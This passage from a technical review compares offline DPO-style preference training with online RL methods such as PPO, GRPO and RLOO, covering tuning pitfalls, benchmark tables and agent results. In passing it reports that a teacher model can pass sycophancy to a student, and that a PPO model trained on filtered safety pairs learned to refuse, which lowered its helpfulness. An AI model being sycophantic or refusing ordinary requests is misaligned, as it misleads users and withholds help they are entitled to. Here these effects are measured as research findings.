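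Answers from stronger models add good answers that the student would rarely write, but they leave out the student's own typical mistakes. Kim and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting in which answers don't influence each other, that DPO never changes the probability of an answer absent from the data. A mistake that only the student makes would therefore survive training there. This fits Tülu 3's finding that including a few of the model's own answers helps.

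### When DPO and RLHF should differ

DPO's derivation starts from the same objective as RLHF, which is why people often call them equivalent. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, object that this depends on the reference model. From the formula for the optimal policy $\pi^*$, the log-odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one are

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

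With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reward difference of 1, the last term is 10. If the reference model's log-odds are −15, the optimal policy's are −5, so it still favours the rejected answer. DPO can then reduce its loss while the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. Yang and colleagues report on their conference poster that the condition failed in 45.5% of cases.

This matters for pairs from other models, since a student may assign a much lower probability to a stronger model's long, unfamiliar answer than to a weak model's short one. But the title overstates the result. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal RLHF policy with the same $\beta$ also ranks these pairs wrongly. Kim and colleagues prove that this policy also minimizes the DPO loss when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, regardless of how the reference model ranks the pair. DPO's result differs from the ideal policy on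 real data, where each pair usually has a single label and DPO keeps pushing the probabilities of the two answers apart.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, ask instead what each model is able to represent. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimization:

| | Policy can represent the best policy | Policy can't |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model can represent the true reward | Tie | RLHF is at least as good |
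| Reward model can't | DPO is at least as good | Either can win |

In the bottom right cell, RLHF and offline DPO tie if the two models have exactly the same limitations, and online DPO can beat both. Small experiments with GPT-2 were consistent with the table.

In Shi and colleagues' analysis, RLHF has an advantage over DPO when data are limited. If only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward, a reward model's error can shrink like $k \log d / n$ with $n$ comparisons, while DPO's shrinks like $d/n$. With 10,000 features of which 100 matter, that is a factor of about 11, ignoring constants. DPO's task is harder because the policy must estimate at each token how a partial answer will turn out, which depends on the reference model's behaviour as well as the simple reward. The proof covers only a special two-token task, so the factor is only illustrative.

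The table's lower row is the main concern when judging a claim of parity. A weak reward model can lower PPO's performance to DPO's level or below it, and a tie that arises this way would be little evidence of how online sampling performs with a better reward.

### Does a tie measure distillation?

If a stronger model's answers made up for the lack of fresh samples from the model being trained, a tie between offline training and online RL partly reflects the benefit of distillation, which means training a model on a better model's output. The 7B Olmo 3 comparison of DPO with RL is open to this objection.

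Delta learning is the best reply to the objection that DPO on stronger models' answers is only distillation. SFT on a weaker model's answers tends to hurt, yet DPO on the same answers paired with worse ones helps, so a good deal of what DPO learns can't be copying. But in the experiment with no stronger teacher, Llama 3.1 8B gained only 0.4 points from learning to prefer its own answers to its sibling's. The Tülu 3 student gained 6.2 points from Qwen 2.5 3B, which was much better at mathematics. The two gains aren't directly comparable, because Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had already been through Meta's full post-training and had less left to gain. Still, distillation could explain much of the difference, and the sycophancy results show that a teacher can pass on traits that no reader would find in its answers.

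A proper control would give both arms the same teacher, starting SFT model, prompts, loss, judge and number of judged pairs. The offline arm would train on a fixed set of teacher answers. The online arm would also draw on that set, but some of its pairs would include answers newly sampled from the model being trained. A second experiment would remove the teacher from both arms, so the offline arm would train only on answers sampled from the SFT model at the start. If offline training matches online training only when the offline arm alone has the teacher, the match came from distilling the teacher.

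None of these studies ran the whole design, though several ran parts of it. Tang and colleagues gave both arms information from the same pairs, and online training did better, but they used small T5 models and no modern teacher. Lambert and colleagues came closer to current practice by training a reward model on one of Tülu 3's preference mixes and running PPO with the same prompts DPO had used. PPO's average score was slightly lower than DPO's. In their earlier comparison of losses on UltraFeedback, the better PPO run scored 55.5, just above ordinary DPO but slightly below the SFT model both started from.

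In these comparisons, DPO and PPO use largely the same preference information, so distillation alone is a less convincing explanation for their near-ties. The match is incomplete because DPO raises the probability of the teacher's actual sentences relative to the rejected ones, whereas PPO gets only a score from a reward model trained on them. The PPO runs were also untuned, and Lambert and colleagues never tried to improve the reward model. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Tülu 2 models, led by Ivison, in which PPO with a good reward model beat DPO.

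## Checking whether the PPO baseline was properly tuned

Lambert and colleagues called their PPO runs for Tülu 3 untuned, which makes PPO's near-ties with DPO hard to interpret. More can go wrong with PPO than with DPO because PPO trains two networks at once, generates its own data and usually depends on a learned reward. A badly configured run can still finish without an error and score respectably, so a matching DPO score can be mistaken for parity between the two methods.

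### What makes PPO look weak

Small batches hurt PPO most when success is rare. If one program in a hundred passes its tests, about half of all batches of 64 contain no passing program, so PPO has nothing to reinforce. More than 99% of batches of 512 contain at least one.

Most implementations also keep the scale of advantages steady by normalizing them, subtracting the batch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this, the size of each update depends on the scale of the reward and on how many answers happened to do well.

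A frozen reference model can hold PPO back late in training, because the KL penalty keeps pulling the policy towards a model it has outgrown. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, split the penalty between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the current policy $\pi_t$. They prove that this is the same as using a single reference in between:

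$$\pi_{\text{ref}} \propto \pi_0^{\alpha}\, \pi_t^{1-\alpha}$$

If the starting model gives an answer a probability of 1% and the current policy gives it 25%, then $\alpha = 0.5$ puts the reference at about 5%, before rescaling. With this change, PPO's win rate over the starting model on a helpfulness task rose from 80.9% to 90.4%. But the reference can also change too freely. When He and colleagues dropped the starting model entirely in a related method, answers became needlessly long and 8% of them never ended properly.

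The strength of the KL penalty matters too. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues and scored it with a reward model that wasn't used in training. PPO scored 0.720 with a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.05$ and 0.718 at 0.1, but only 0.629 at 0.2. DPO's best score was 0.611, so PPO's clear win would have been close to a tie if PPO had been run only at $\beta = 0.2$.

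A poor reward model is harder to spot. While developing *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, the team tried prompts that its reward model couldn't score reliably. Reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. A good ranking on a reward-model leaderboard doesn't prevent this. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), training with feedback from a leading reward model raised AlpacaEval scores but lowered IFEval scores. Meta said that DPO's clearest lead over PPO in the company's unpublished comparison was also on IFEval.

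PPO's value model is another source of problems. *GRPO-λ* (2025) explains that the policy is already competent when reinforcement learning begins, while the value model still has to catch up. A setting called $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much PPO relies on the value model. At $\lambda = 1$, a token's advantage is the reward that eventually arrived minus the value model's prediction. Lower settings give less weight to distant rewards and more to predictions. At the common setting of 0.95, the final reward has a direct weight of $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, for a token 100 places before the end of an answer. Nearly all of that token's signal comes from the value model, so bad predictions lead to a bad update.

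Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) list several remedies in *OpenRLHF*, a software framework: starting the value model from the reward model's weights, giving it a higher learning rate than the policy, and freezing the policy at first so that the value model can catch up. Lambert and colleagues also got their best RLVR results by starting the value model from a reward model.

| Fault | What the training curves tend to show | Usual fix |
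|---|---|---|
| Batch too small | Reward jumps about, and repeated runs end far apart | Larger batches |
| Advantages not normalized | KL rises in sudden jumps | Normalize over each batch |
| Reference frozen too long, or $\beta$ too high | Reward and KL both level off early | A moving reference, or a lower $\beta$ |
| $\beta$ too low | KL keeps climbing, and answers become long or odd | A higher $\beta$ |
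| Poor reward model | Training reward rises while benchmarks or independent judges' scores fall | A better reward model, or prompts it can score |
| Poor value model | Its prediction error stays high, and reward stalls or dips at the start | Better initialization, a higher $\lambda$ |

These are rules of thumb, and several faults can produce the same curve. PPO's training objective is a poor guide to whether it was tuned well. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) cites earlier research in which steps that raised the objective often lowered the true reward. A reader needs at least the reward, the KL divergence and a score that PPO didn't train on, but many papers publish only that score.

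### Three fixes for PPO on code

The best demonstration of how much PPO tuning can matter is now fairly old. Xu and colleagues started with a PPO implementation that used batches of 64, then added advantage normalization, large batches and a reference model that slowly follows the policy. They tested each version on dialogue with Llama 2 7B and on two sets of programming problems, APPS and CodeContest, with Code Llama 34B. The APPS scores are the share of problems that at least one of five programs solved. For the CodeContest column, the model could generate 1,000 programs per problem.

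| Training | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition | CodeContest | Dialogue reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 12.0% | 0.532 |
| Baseline PPO | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 0.706 |
| + normalized advantages | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 15.4% | 0.716 |
| + large batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 19.6% | 0.716 |
| + moving reference | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 21.4% | 0.718 |

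On the introductory problems, baseline PPO scored less than half as high as the SFT model. With all three fixes, PPO scored 5.8 points above the SFT model. A team that tested only the baseline could have concluded in good faith that PPO makes code models much worse. Normalization made the biggest difference on these problems, but Xu and colleagues added the fixes in a fixed order, so the table doesn't show the effect of each one alone.

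On dialogue, baseline PPO achieved 94% of the full version's gain over SFT. Good dialogue results therefore give little assurance that the same settings will work on code. PPO's lead over DPO on dialogue didn't depend on the fixes, since even the baseline scored 0.706, well above DPO's 0.611.

Disappointing PPO results don't always come from poor tuning, though. Even with the fixes, PPO on Code Llama 7B solved 29.4% of the introductory problems, slightly less than the SFT model's 30.0%. PPO produced gains only with the 13- and 34-billion-parameter models.

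### How DPO did in the same study

Xu and colleagues also tested DPO in rounds, using a reward model or unit tests to label answers from recent models. On dialogue, this raised DPO's reward from 0.611 to 0.678, still below PPO's 0.718. In GPT-4's comparisons on 100 prompts, PPO beat ordinary DPO by 42 to 30, with 28 ties, and beat DPO in rounds by 36 to 28. Human raters also preferred PPO to ordinary DPO, by 45 to 29. With only 100 prompts, these margins are at best weak evidence that PPO is better.

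The safety experiments show how much DPO depends on the match between its data and its starting model. They started with a Llama 2 7B model trained with SFT on Alpaca and used a different dataset, SafeRLHF, whose annotators labeled answers for helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness below is relative to Beaver, a model that SafeRLHF's creators released.

| Training | Helpfulness | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
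| SFT on Alpaca | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO from the Alpaca model | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after more SFT, on SafeRLHF's safe answers | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| Same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| Same, also without pairs of two safe answers | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| DPO in rounds, fourth round | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 1.69 | 99.5% |

DPO in rounds matched PPO on safety but was much less helpful, so someone who measured only safety would have found parity.

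The paper's main results table compares PPO on the unfiltered pairs with DPO on the pairs left after both filters, so the comparison is less fair than it looks. In the appendix, PPO with both filters gave safe answers 94.9% of the time, but its helpfulness score fell to −8.04 because the model learned to refuse. DPO did better on those filtered pairs, though the PPO runs may have started from a different SFT model.

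DPO did badly on code. On APPS, DPO in rounds scored below SFT at all three model sizes. At 34B, it scored 34.2% on the introductory problems, compared with 38.6% for SFT. DPO's results again depended heavily on the starting model. With Code Llama 13B, DPO averaged 12.8% when it started from the SFT model and 0.24% when it started from the pretrained one, while PPO averaged 15.1% and 13.8% from the same two models. On CodeContest's test set, ordinary DPO solved no problems and DPO in rounds solved 3.2%, compared with 15.2% for SFT and 22.4% for PPO.

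### Tülu 3's two comparisons

The earlier of Tülu 3's two comparisons, on UltraFeedback, was the one that led Lambert and colleagues to choose length-normalized DPO. For PPO, they trained a reward model on the same data and took the settings from the 2024 study led by Ivison. These are the average benchmark scores for every run they list:

| Method | Settings tried | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
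| SFT, the starting point | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8, 52.9 |
| Ordinary DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5, 55.5 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8, 53.4, 55.2, 55.7, 56.1, 57.3 |

The best length-normalized run beat the best PPO run by 1.8 points. But the six length-normalized runs differed by up to 10.5 points, so the settings mattered far more than the method. Three of the six scored below PPO's 55.5.

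Length-normalized DPO also had six runs to PPO's two, so it had more chances of a high score by luck. If we pick two of the six runs at random and keep the better one, its score averages 56.1, which cuts the expected lead over PPO from 1.8 points to about 0.6. This estimate is rough, because the team kept tuning length-normalized DPO after it looked promising. PPO also used batches of 64, the size at which Xu and colleagues found that PPO failed on code.

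PPO's average stayed slightly below DPO's in the later, more careful comparison, which used one of Tülu 3's own preference mixes. Lambert and colleagues tried KL penalties from 0.01 to 0.05 and two learning-rate warm-up schedules.

They trained the reward model only once, partly because a reward model's benchmark score doesn't reliably predict how well PPO will do with it. So they varied the settings that are easy to change but not the reward model, which may have mattered most. They also kept $\lambda$ at 0.95. They write that more tuning or compute could well have raised PPO's score, and the gap was small enough that a modest improvement would have reversed the ranking. This comparison is evidence that PPO with little tuning can roughly match DPO, but it doesn't show that DPO matches PPO at its best.

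### Replacing PPO with a simpler online method

If PPO's value model and settings are the problem, one remedy is to use a simpler online algorithm. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that language models don't need most of PPO's components, because a pretrained policy already concentrates on a few sensible tokens and its updates are stable. In their PPO runs, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm. Reward fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0, which made PPO rely more on the value model.

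Their preferred method is REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). It samples $k$ answers per prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j$$

For the four answers to 17 × 24, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the right answer gets an advantage of 1 and each wrong one gets −1/3. The ratio is 3 to 1, as in GRPO. The method needs no value model.

The table gives win rates, judged by GPT-4, against reference summaries or the preferred answers in the dialogue data. "Vanilla policy gradient" is PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and no clipping.

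| Method | Summarization, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 answers | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, 4 answers | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

On Llama 7B, DPO beat PPO by 29.9 points, but RLOO, another online method, beat DPO by 2.2. Comparing only PPO with DPO would therefore have made offline training look far better than online training. The PPO model's answers on this task averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO. Even without a training curve, an average that short suggests that the PPO run went wrong.

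Ahmadian and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on Anthropic's dialogue data in 2024. PPO lost badly to DPO in Ahmadian and colleagues' study but beat it in Xu and colleagues' study. The base models and the judging differed somewhat, but the PPO implementation seems the most likely reason. Xu and colleagues normalized advantages and used $\lambda = 1$. Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO, and kept $\beta$ at 0.1 for their main dialogue results.

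### Later studies with more equal effort

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, made the most systematic attempt at equal tuning. They gave each of seventeen algorithms the same compute budget and tried three values of three settings, or 27 combinations, on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. With a 7-billion-parameter model as judge, these were the win rates over the SFT model:

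| Method | Summarization | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| Online DPO | 69% | 69% |
| Best-of-n cloning | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

PPO again did worse than simpler online methods. This study ran DPO online, so DPO's lead over PPO isn't evidence for offline training. Best-of-n cloning, which imitates the best of several sampled answers, nearly matched REINFORCE on summarization but fell well behind on dialogue.

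An equal number of tries also doesn't guarantee equal tuning. The three settings tuned for PPO were the learning rate, the KL penalty and the sampling temperature, which leaves out batch size, the value model and $\lambda$. In two of the three set-ups, PPO's best learning rate was the lowest one tried, so an even lower one might have been better.

He and colleagues compared offline and online methods on Qwen2-7B, running each method three times. A larger Qwen model supplied the feedback, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the results. The scores are win rates against the starting model.

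| Method | Summarization | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 67.2% | 81.3% | 77.9% |
| PPO | 72.9% | 80.6% | 82.9% |
| Online DPO | 78.5% | 88.9% | 83.6% |
| RLOO | 77.6% | 88.0% | 85.0% |
| GRPO | 83.0% | 86.9% | 85.5% |

On helpfulness, offline DPO tied with PPO but trailed the other three online methods by 5.6 to 7.5 points, so the tie was due to PPO's weakness. PPO was also erratic in a second set of experiments, with Qwen2.5-7B. Its summarization win rate varied by ±5.8 points across runs, compared with ±1.5 for RLOO and ±1.7 for GRPO.

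### The DPO baseline needs checking too

An online method's win over a badly tuned DPO run is equally weak evidence. Xu and colleagues added three techniques to PPO and chose its checkpoints on validation data. For DPO, they fixed the learning rate at $10^{-6}$, searched over batch sizes, and found little difference among three values of $\beta$.

The DPO model scored zero on CodeContest because its training had broken down. It wrote meaningless snippets, although the SFT model it started from solved 15.2% of the problems. A lower learning rate or an SFT term on the preferred answers, like the one Meta used for Llama 3, might have prevented this, but the paper's description of DPO's settings mentions neither. DPO also trained on programs that came with the dataset, while PPO trained on programs it generated itself. The result shows that DPO can fail badly on code, but the 22.4-point gap between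 PPO and DPO isn't a fair estimate of the benefit of online training.

The same caution applies to the good results for RLOO. Ahmadian and colleagues list learning-rate searches for RLOO, RAFT, PPO and the vanilla policy gradient, but none for DPO.

Giving every method identical settings doesn't solve the problem, because a good learning rate for one loss may be a bad one for another. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) used the same learning rate and schedule throughout. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, a version of GRPO solved 58.0% of GSM8K problems, SFT 54.4% and DPO 49.1%. CISPO, another online GRPO variant, solved only 5.2%, far below the model's 31.2% before training. If Li had tested only one of these two online methods, online training could have appeared about 9 points better than DPO or about 44 points worse.

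SimPO did worst among the offline methods at this size, but Li ran it with $\beta = 0.1$, while Lambert and colleagues had used values of 2 and 10 for the same loss.

The online advantage that Tang and colleagues found holds up better, because the offline arm got most of the tuning.

### Which parity cases survive

One quick check is whether the online run improved on its starting model. In Tülu 3's comparison on UltraFeedback, neither PPO run did, so DPO's similar score there isn't informative. He et al. also report a near-tie between GRPO and repeated SFT on best-of-n answers, using a set of helpfulness prompts. GRPO's win rate against the starting model was 50.5% and repeated SFT's was 49.8%, so neither improved much on it, while RLOO reached 52.3% in the same set-up.

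| Claim of parity | How well the online baseline was tuned | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| RAFT against PPO (Dong and colleagues) | Narrow search, and PPO trained only small added matrices | No |
| Expert iteration against PPO (Havrilla and colleagues) | Several PPO variants, with a verifiable reward | Probably, for those models |
| RAFT++ against GRPO (Xiong and colleagues) | Batch sizes and learning rate tuned for every method | Yes |
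| Offline filtering against online IPO on Chatbot Arena (Tang and colleagues) | One configuration, tuned on another task | Uncertain |
| DPO against PPO for Llama 3 (Meta) | Unpublished | Impossible to judge |
| DPO against PPO on Tülu 3's own preference mix (Lambert and colleagues) | Small search, reward model trained once | Uncertain |
| DPO against PPO (Hu and colleagues) | Many stabilizing measures | Yes, but the test was very noisy |
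| DPO against RL for Olmo 3 Think 7B (Ai2) | RL probably stopped too early | Uncertain |

The comparison by Hu and colleagues is the strongest evidence here for offline DPO. They built their software to run PPO well, and PPO beat the SFT model 63.5% of the time, while DPO beat it 60.1% of the time. With only 160 prompts, each figure had a standard error of 3.8 points, so the two methods could be tied or PPO could have a useful lead.

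The comparison between RAFT++ and GRPO is the strongest case overall. GRPO has no value model to mistune, and a program checked the answers, so a faulty reward model couldn't have held GRPO back. A program also checked the answers in the comparison between expert iteration and PPO. But both filtering methods kept generating new answers during training, RAFT++ continuously and expert iteration between rounds.

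## Which tasks show parity and which do not

Offline training on a fixed dataset has come closest to online training on safety and factual questions. It has usually done worse than online training on mathematics, code and chat scored by an AI judge. The evidence on long agent tasks is the hardest to interpret, because the best-known offline result there has no matched online run. The kind of task may not be the cause of this pattern, since tasks also differ in how accurate the reward is and how often the starting model already succeeds.

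### Two comparisons that cover several tasks

The broadest early comparison is now mainly of historical interest, because it used a model built on Llama 2. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods by training Tülu 2 13B with each on five preference datasets: votes from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, votes from Chatbot Arena, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH-RLHF), and two sets of AI-labeled answers, Nectar and UltraFeedback. DPO trained directly on the preference pairs. For PPO, the team trained a reward model on the same pairs and used prompts from the same dataset, so neither method had extra preference labels. The team tuned the settings for both methods in pilot runs.

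The table shows PPO's score minus DPO's in six categories, which together cover 11 benchmarks.

| Category | Stack Exchange | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | +4.0 | +0.5 | +1.7 | +6.6 | +1.8 | +2.9 |
| Safety | +0.6 | +12.1 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.1 | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | 0.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 | +5.4 | +1.1 | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.7 | −1.1 | +0.4 | −1.0 | +1.6 | +0.1 |
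| Factuality | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.0 | −2.7 | −2.0 | −8.0 | +2.2 | −2.5 |
| All six | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.7 |

PPO's overall lead of 0.7 points is small, but it was ahead on all five datasets. The results by category are less consistent across datasets, and PPO led on every dataset only in coding. Its lead in safety came entirely from Chatbot Arena, and most of its lead in reasoning came from Nectar.

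Lanchantin and colleagues ran a newer comparison, training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately for mathematics and chat. For mathematics, a program checked final answers to about 260,000 problems from the NuminaMath collection. For chat, an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored answers to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They then used DPO to train on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. GPT-4o judged the two chat benchmarks in the table, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

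| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO scored below the online methods on every benchmark, although the gap on AMC23, a small set of competition problems, is within the noise. Online DPO and GRPO were close on mathematics, and each led on one of the two chat benchmarks. Refreshing the model's answers occasionally nearly closed the gap, so offline DPO seems to have fallen behind because its answers were never refreshed. Refreshing every 100 updates gave 58.9 on Math500, and refreshing every 5 updates gave 58.5 on AlpacaEval 2 and 49.8 on Arena-Hard.

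### Open-ended chat

Offline DPO's largest deficit in that table is on AlpacaEval 2, where it trailed online DPO by 23.4 points. Part of this gap may come from the amount of data. The chat runs lasted up to 1,500 steps, and one pass through the 1,000 prompts took 32 steps. The online run could therefore collect more than 40 new pairs per prompt, while the offline run apparently reused one pair per prompt. The reward model also favoured long answers, and the online runs learned to exploit this, although Lanchantin and colleagues corrected for length when choosing which checkpoint to evaluate.

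The near-tie on instruction following in the Tülu 2 experiments comes from averaging opposite results. The category score averages two versions of AlpacaEval with IFEval. Ivison and colleagues report that PPO tended to do better on both versions of AlpacaEval, and by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. Since the category average differed by only 0.1 points, PPO must have trailed on IFEval by about 3 points or more.

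This fits Meta's statement about Llama 3 that DPO did better than PPO, especially on benchmarks like IFEval. It also fits a result from Ivison and colleagues. When they extended their best PPO run to three passes through the prompts, its AlpacaEval 2 score kept improving, but its IFEval score peaked halfway through the first pass and then declined. So a team that measures chat quality with an AI judge will probably find that online training does better, while one that uses IFEval might find parity or even a lead for DPO.

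### Safety and factual questions

On safety, DPO and PPO scored within 0.7 points of each other on four of the five datasets. The SFT model had already scored 91.8, so neither method had much room to improve.

Chatbot Arena is the exception. Training on its data lowered safety to 67.3 with DPO and 79.4 with PPO, probably because Arena's volunteers often prefer the more toxic answer. PPO's 12-point lead means it learned less of this bad preference, which is useful but isn't evidence that online training teaches safety better. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, DPO in rounds also matched PPO on safety, but with lower helpfulness.

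Neither method changed the SFT model's factual knowledge score by more than 0.6 points. The model apparently learned few new facts from the preference pairs, so this tie is weak evidence about either method.

Truthfulness is the one category where DPO was clearly ahead of PPO. The test, TruthfulQA, asks questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. DPO scored higher when the models were trained on four of the datasets, but PPO scored higher with UltraFeedback, which gave both methods their best overall results.

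### Mathematics and code

For mathematics, the evidence favours online training over training on a fixed dataset. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO beat offline DPO by 5.0 points on Math500 and 3.2 on NuminaMath. RAFT++ came close to GRPO on mathematics, but it sampled new answers at every iteration, so its result doesn't contradict this.

The mathematics comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the online runs updated the reference model along with the model that generated the answers, while the offline run kept its reference fixed. Without those updates, online DPO's answers tended to become extremely short and its reward fell. The online runs also received correct verdicts on new answers throughout training, which gave them information the offline run lacked. In the Tülu 2 experiments, where PPO's reward model learned from the same pairs as DPO, PPO led in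 reasoning by only 1.3 points.

That reasoning score combines GSM8K with a set of varied puzzles. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO models were far more likely than DPO models to write out their reasoning without being shown how, and suggested that this explains the gain. If so, PPO may have mostly taught the model to use an ability it already had.

On code, PPO scored an average of 2.9 points higher than DPO, and more than half of that gap came from DPO making the model worse. The SFT model scored 45.1. PPO raised this to an average of 46.4, and DPO lowered it to 43.5. The preference data were mostly general conversation, and the coding score counts a problem as solved if any of ten attempts passes, so the result may partly reflect DPO's answers becoming less varied.

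Xu and colleagues found a much larger advantage for PPO on competition programming, though their DPO run had broken down. Offline DPO beat RL on code for Olmo 3 Think 7B, but only the DPO run used answers from a stronger model.

### Long agent tasks

Offline training would save the most work on agent tasks, because each new attempt may involve dozens of searches and web pages. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent without online reinforcement learning. The agent searches the web, reads pages, runs code and combines what it finds into an answer.

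The team ran SFT on Qwen3-8B with about 33,000 research sessions, most of them generated by proprietary models. The resulting model then attempted each task several times. Another language model scored the attempts, and the team paired the two best with the two worst. Filtering left about 21,000 pairs for one pass of DPO.

The table compares the agent with others trained online. GAIA covers general assistant tasks, BrowseComp covers web searches for hard-to-find facts, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) consists of difficult expert questions.

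| Agent | GAIA | BrowseComp, Chinese | BrowseComp, English | HLE | XBench-DeepSearch | WebWalkerQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker-8B, SFT | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 | 11.7 | 48.0 | 60.0 |
| OffSeeker-8B, DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 | 13.8 | 49.0 | 61.7 |
| WebExplorer-8B, RL | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 | 12.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 |
| WebSailor-32B, RL | 53.2 | 25.5 | 10.5 | – | 53.3 | – |
| WebSailor-v2-30B, SFT | 66.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 | 23.9 | – | – |
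| WebSailor-v2-30B, RL | 74.1 | 44.1 | 35.3 | 30.6 | – | – |

OffSeeker and WebExplorer are the same size, and each won three benchmarks, with averages of 35.9 and 36.2 respectively. OffSeeker also roughly matched WebSailor-32B, a model four times as large. This impressive practical result shows that a small team can build a competitive research agent offline.

Comparing OffSeeker with WebExplorer and WebSailor-32B doesn't show that offline and online training are equally effective, because neither the data nor the starting checkpoints were matched. WebExplorer's SFT used about 13,000 examples, fewer than half as many as OffSeeker's. WebSailor-32B differed in both base model and data. Zhou and colleagues ran GRPO for 50 steps on an 8-billion-parameter model after SFT, but they used the run to measure cost and didn't compare its final score with DPO's.

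The gains within each recipe are more informative than the final scores. DPO added 2.7 points to OffSeeker's average on the first four benchmarks. RL added 10.4 points to WebSailor-v2's average on the same four, which suggests that online training can help more on these tasks. But RL changed the scores of another agent, DeepDive-9B, by only −0.6 on Chinese BrowseComp, +0.7 on English BrowseComp and +3.0 on XBench. These agents differ too much in size and data to show what the same model would have gained from each method.

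OffSeeker's gain from DPO is also uncertain. In a separate test of context length, Zhou and colleagues report 56.3 on GAIA and 30.0 on Chinese BrowseComp at the longest setting. Both scores exceed the main DPO results by more than those results exceed SFT, so evaluation details may affect scores as much as the DPO stage does.

### When judging is easier than answering

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, predict where parity should appear. They start by asking why online training usually produces better policies than offline training, even though a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the preference pairs it was trained on, and sampling from the policy adds none. They prove that the two methods give equally good policies if the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions and training finds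 the exact optimum.

One proposed explanation is that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. In a maze, for example, a model can judge a route if it knows that the route should reach the exit without going through walls, and a few examples can teach that. To produce a route, the model has to know which way to turn at every junction, which takes far more examples if it must learn directly from preferences.

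The same difference appears in the mathematics of language models. A reward model gives one score, $r(x,y)$, to a finished answer. A policy has to score each possible next token $a$ after a partial answer $y_{<t}$. If we leave out the reference model and set $\beta$ to 1, the ideal score is

$$Q(x, y_{<t}, a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } y_{<t},\, a} e^{\,r(x,y)}$$

The sum covers every way the answer could continue. DPO has to learn these scores directly from the pairs, even when the reward follows a simple rule. Online training first learns the simple rule, then uses sampling to work out what it implies for each token. In effect, it searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, so it should need fewer preference pairs than DPO.

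Swamy and colleagues tested this on Reddit summarization with Pythia models. They used the DPO loss and the same hyperparameters for offline and online training. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the offline policy and was trained on the same preference pairs. For the online stage, they sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy and ran DPO on the ones the reward model ranked highest and lowest.

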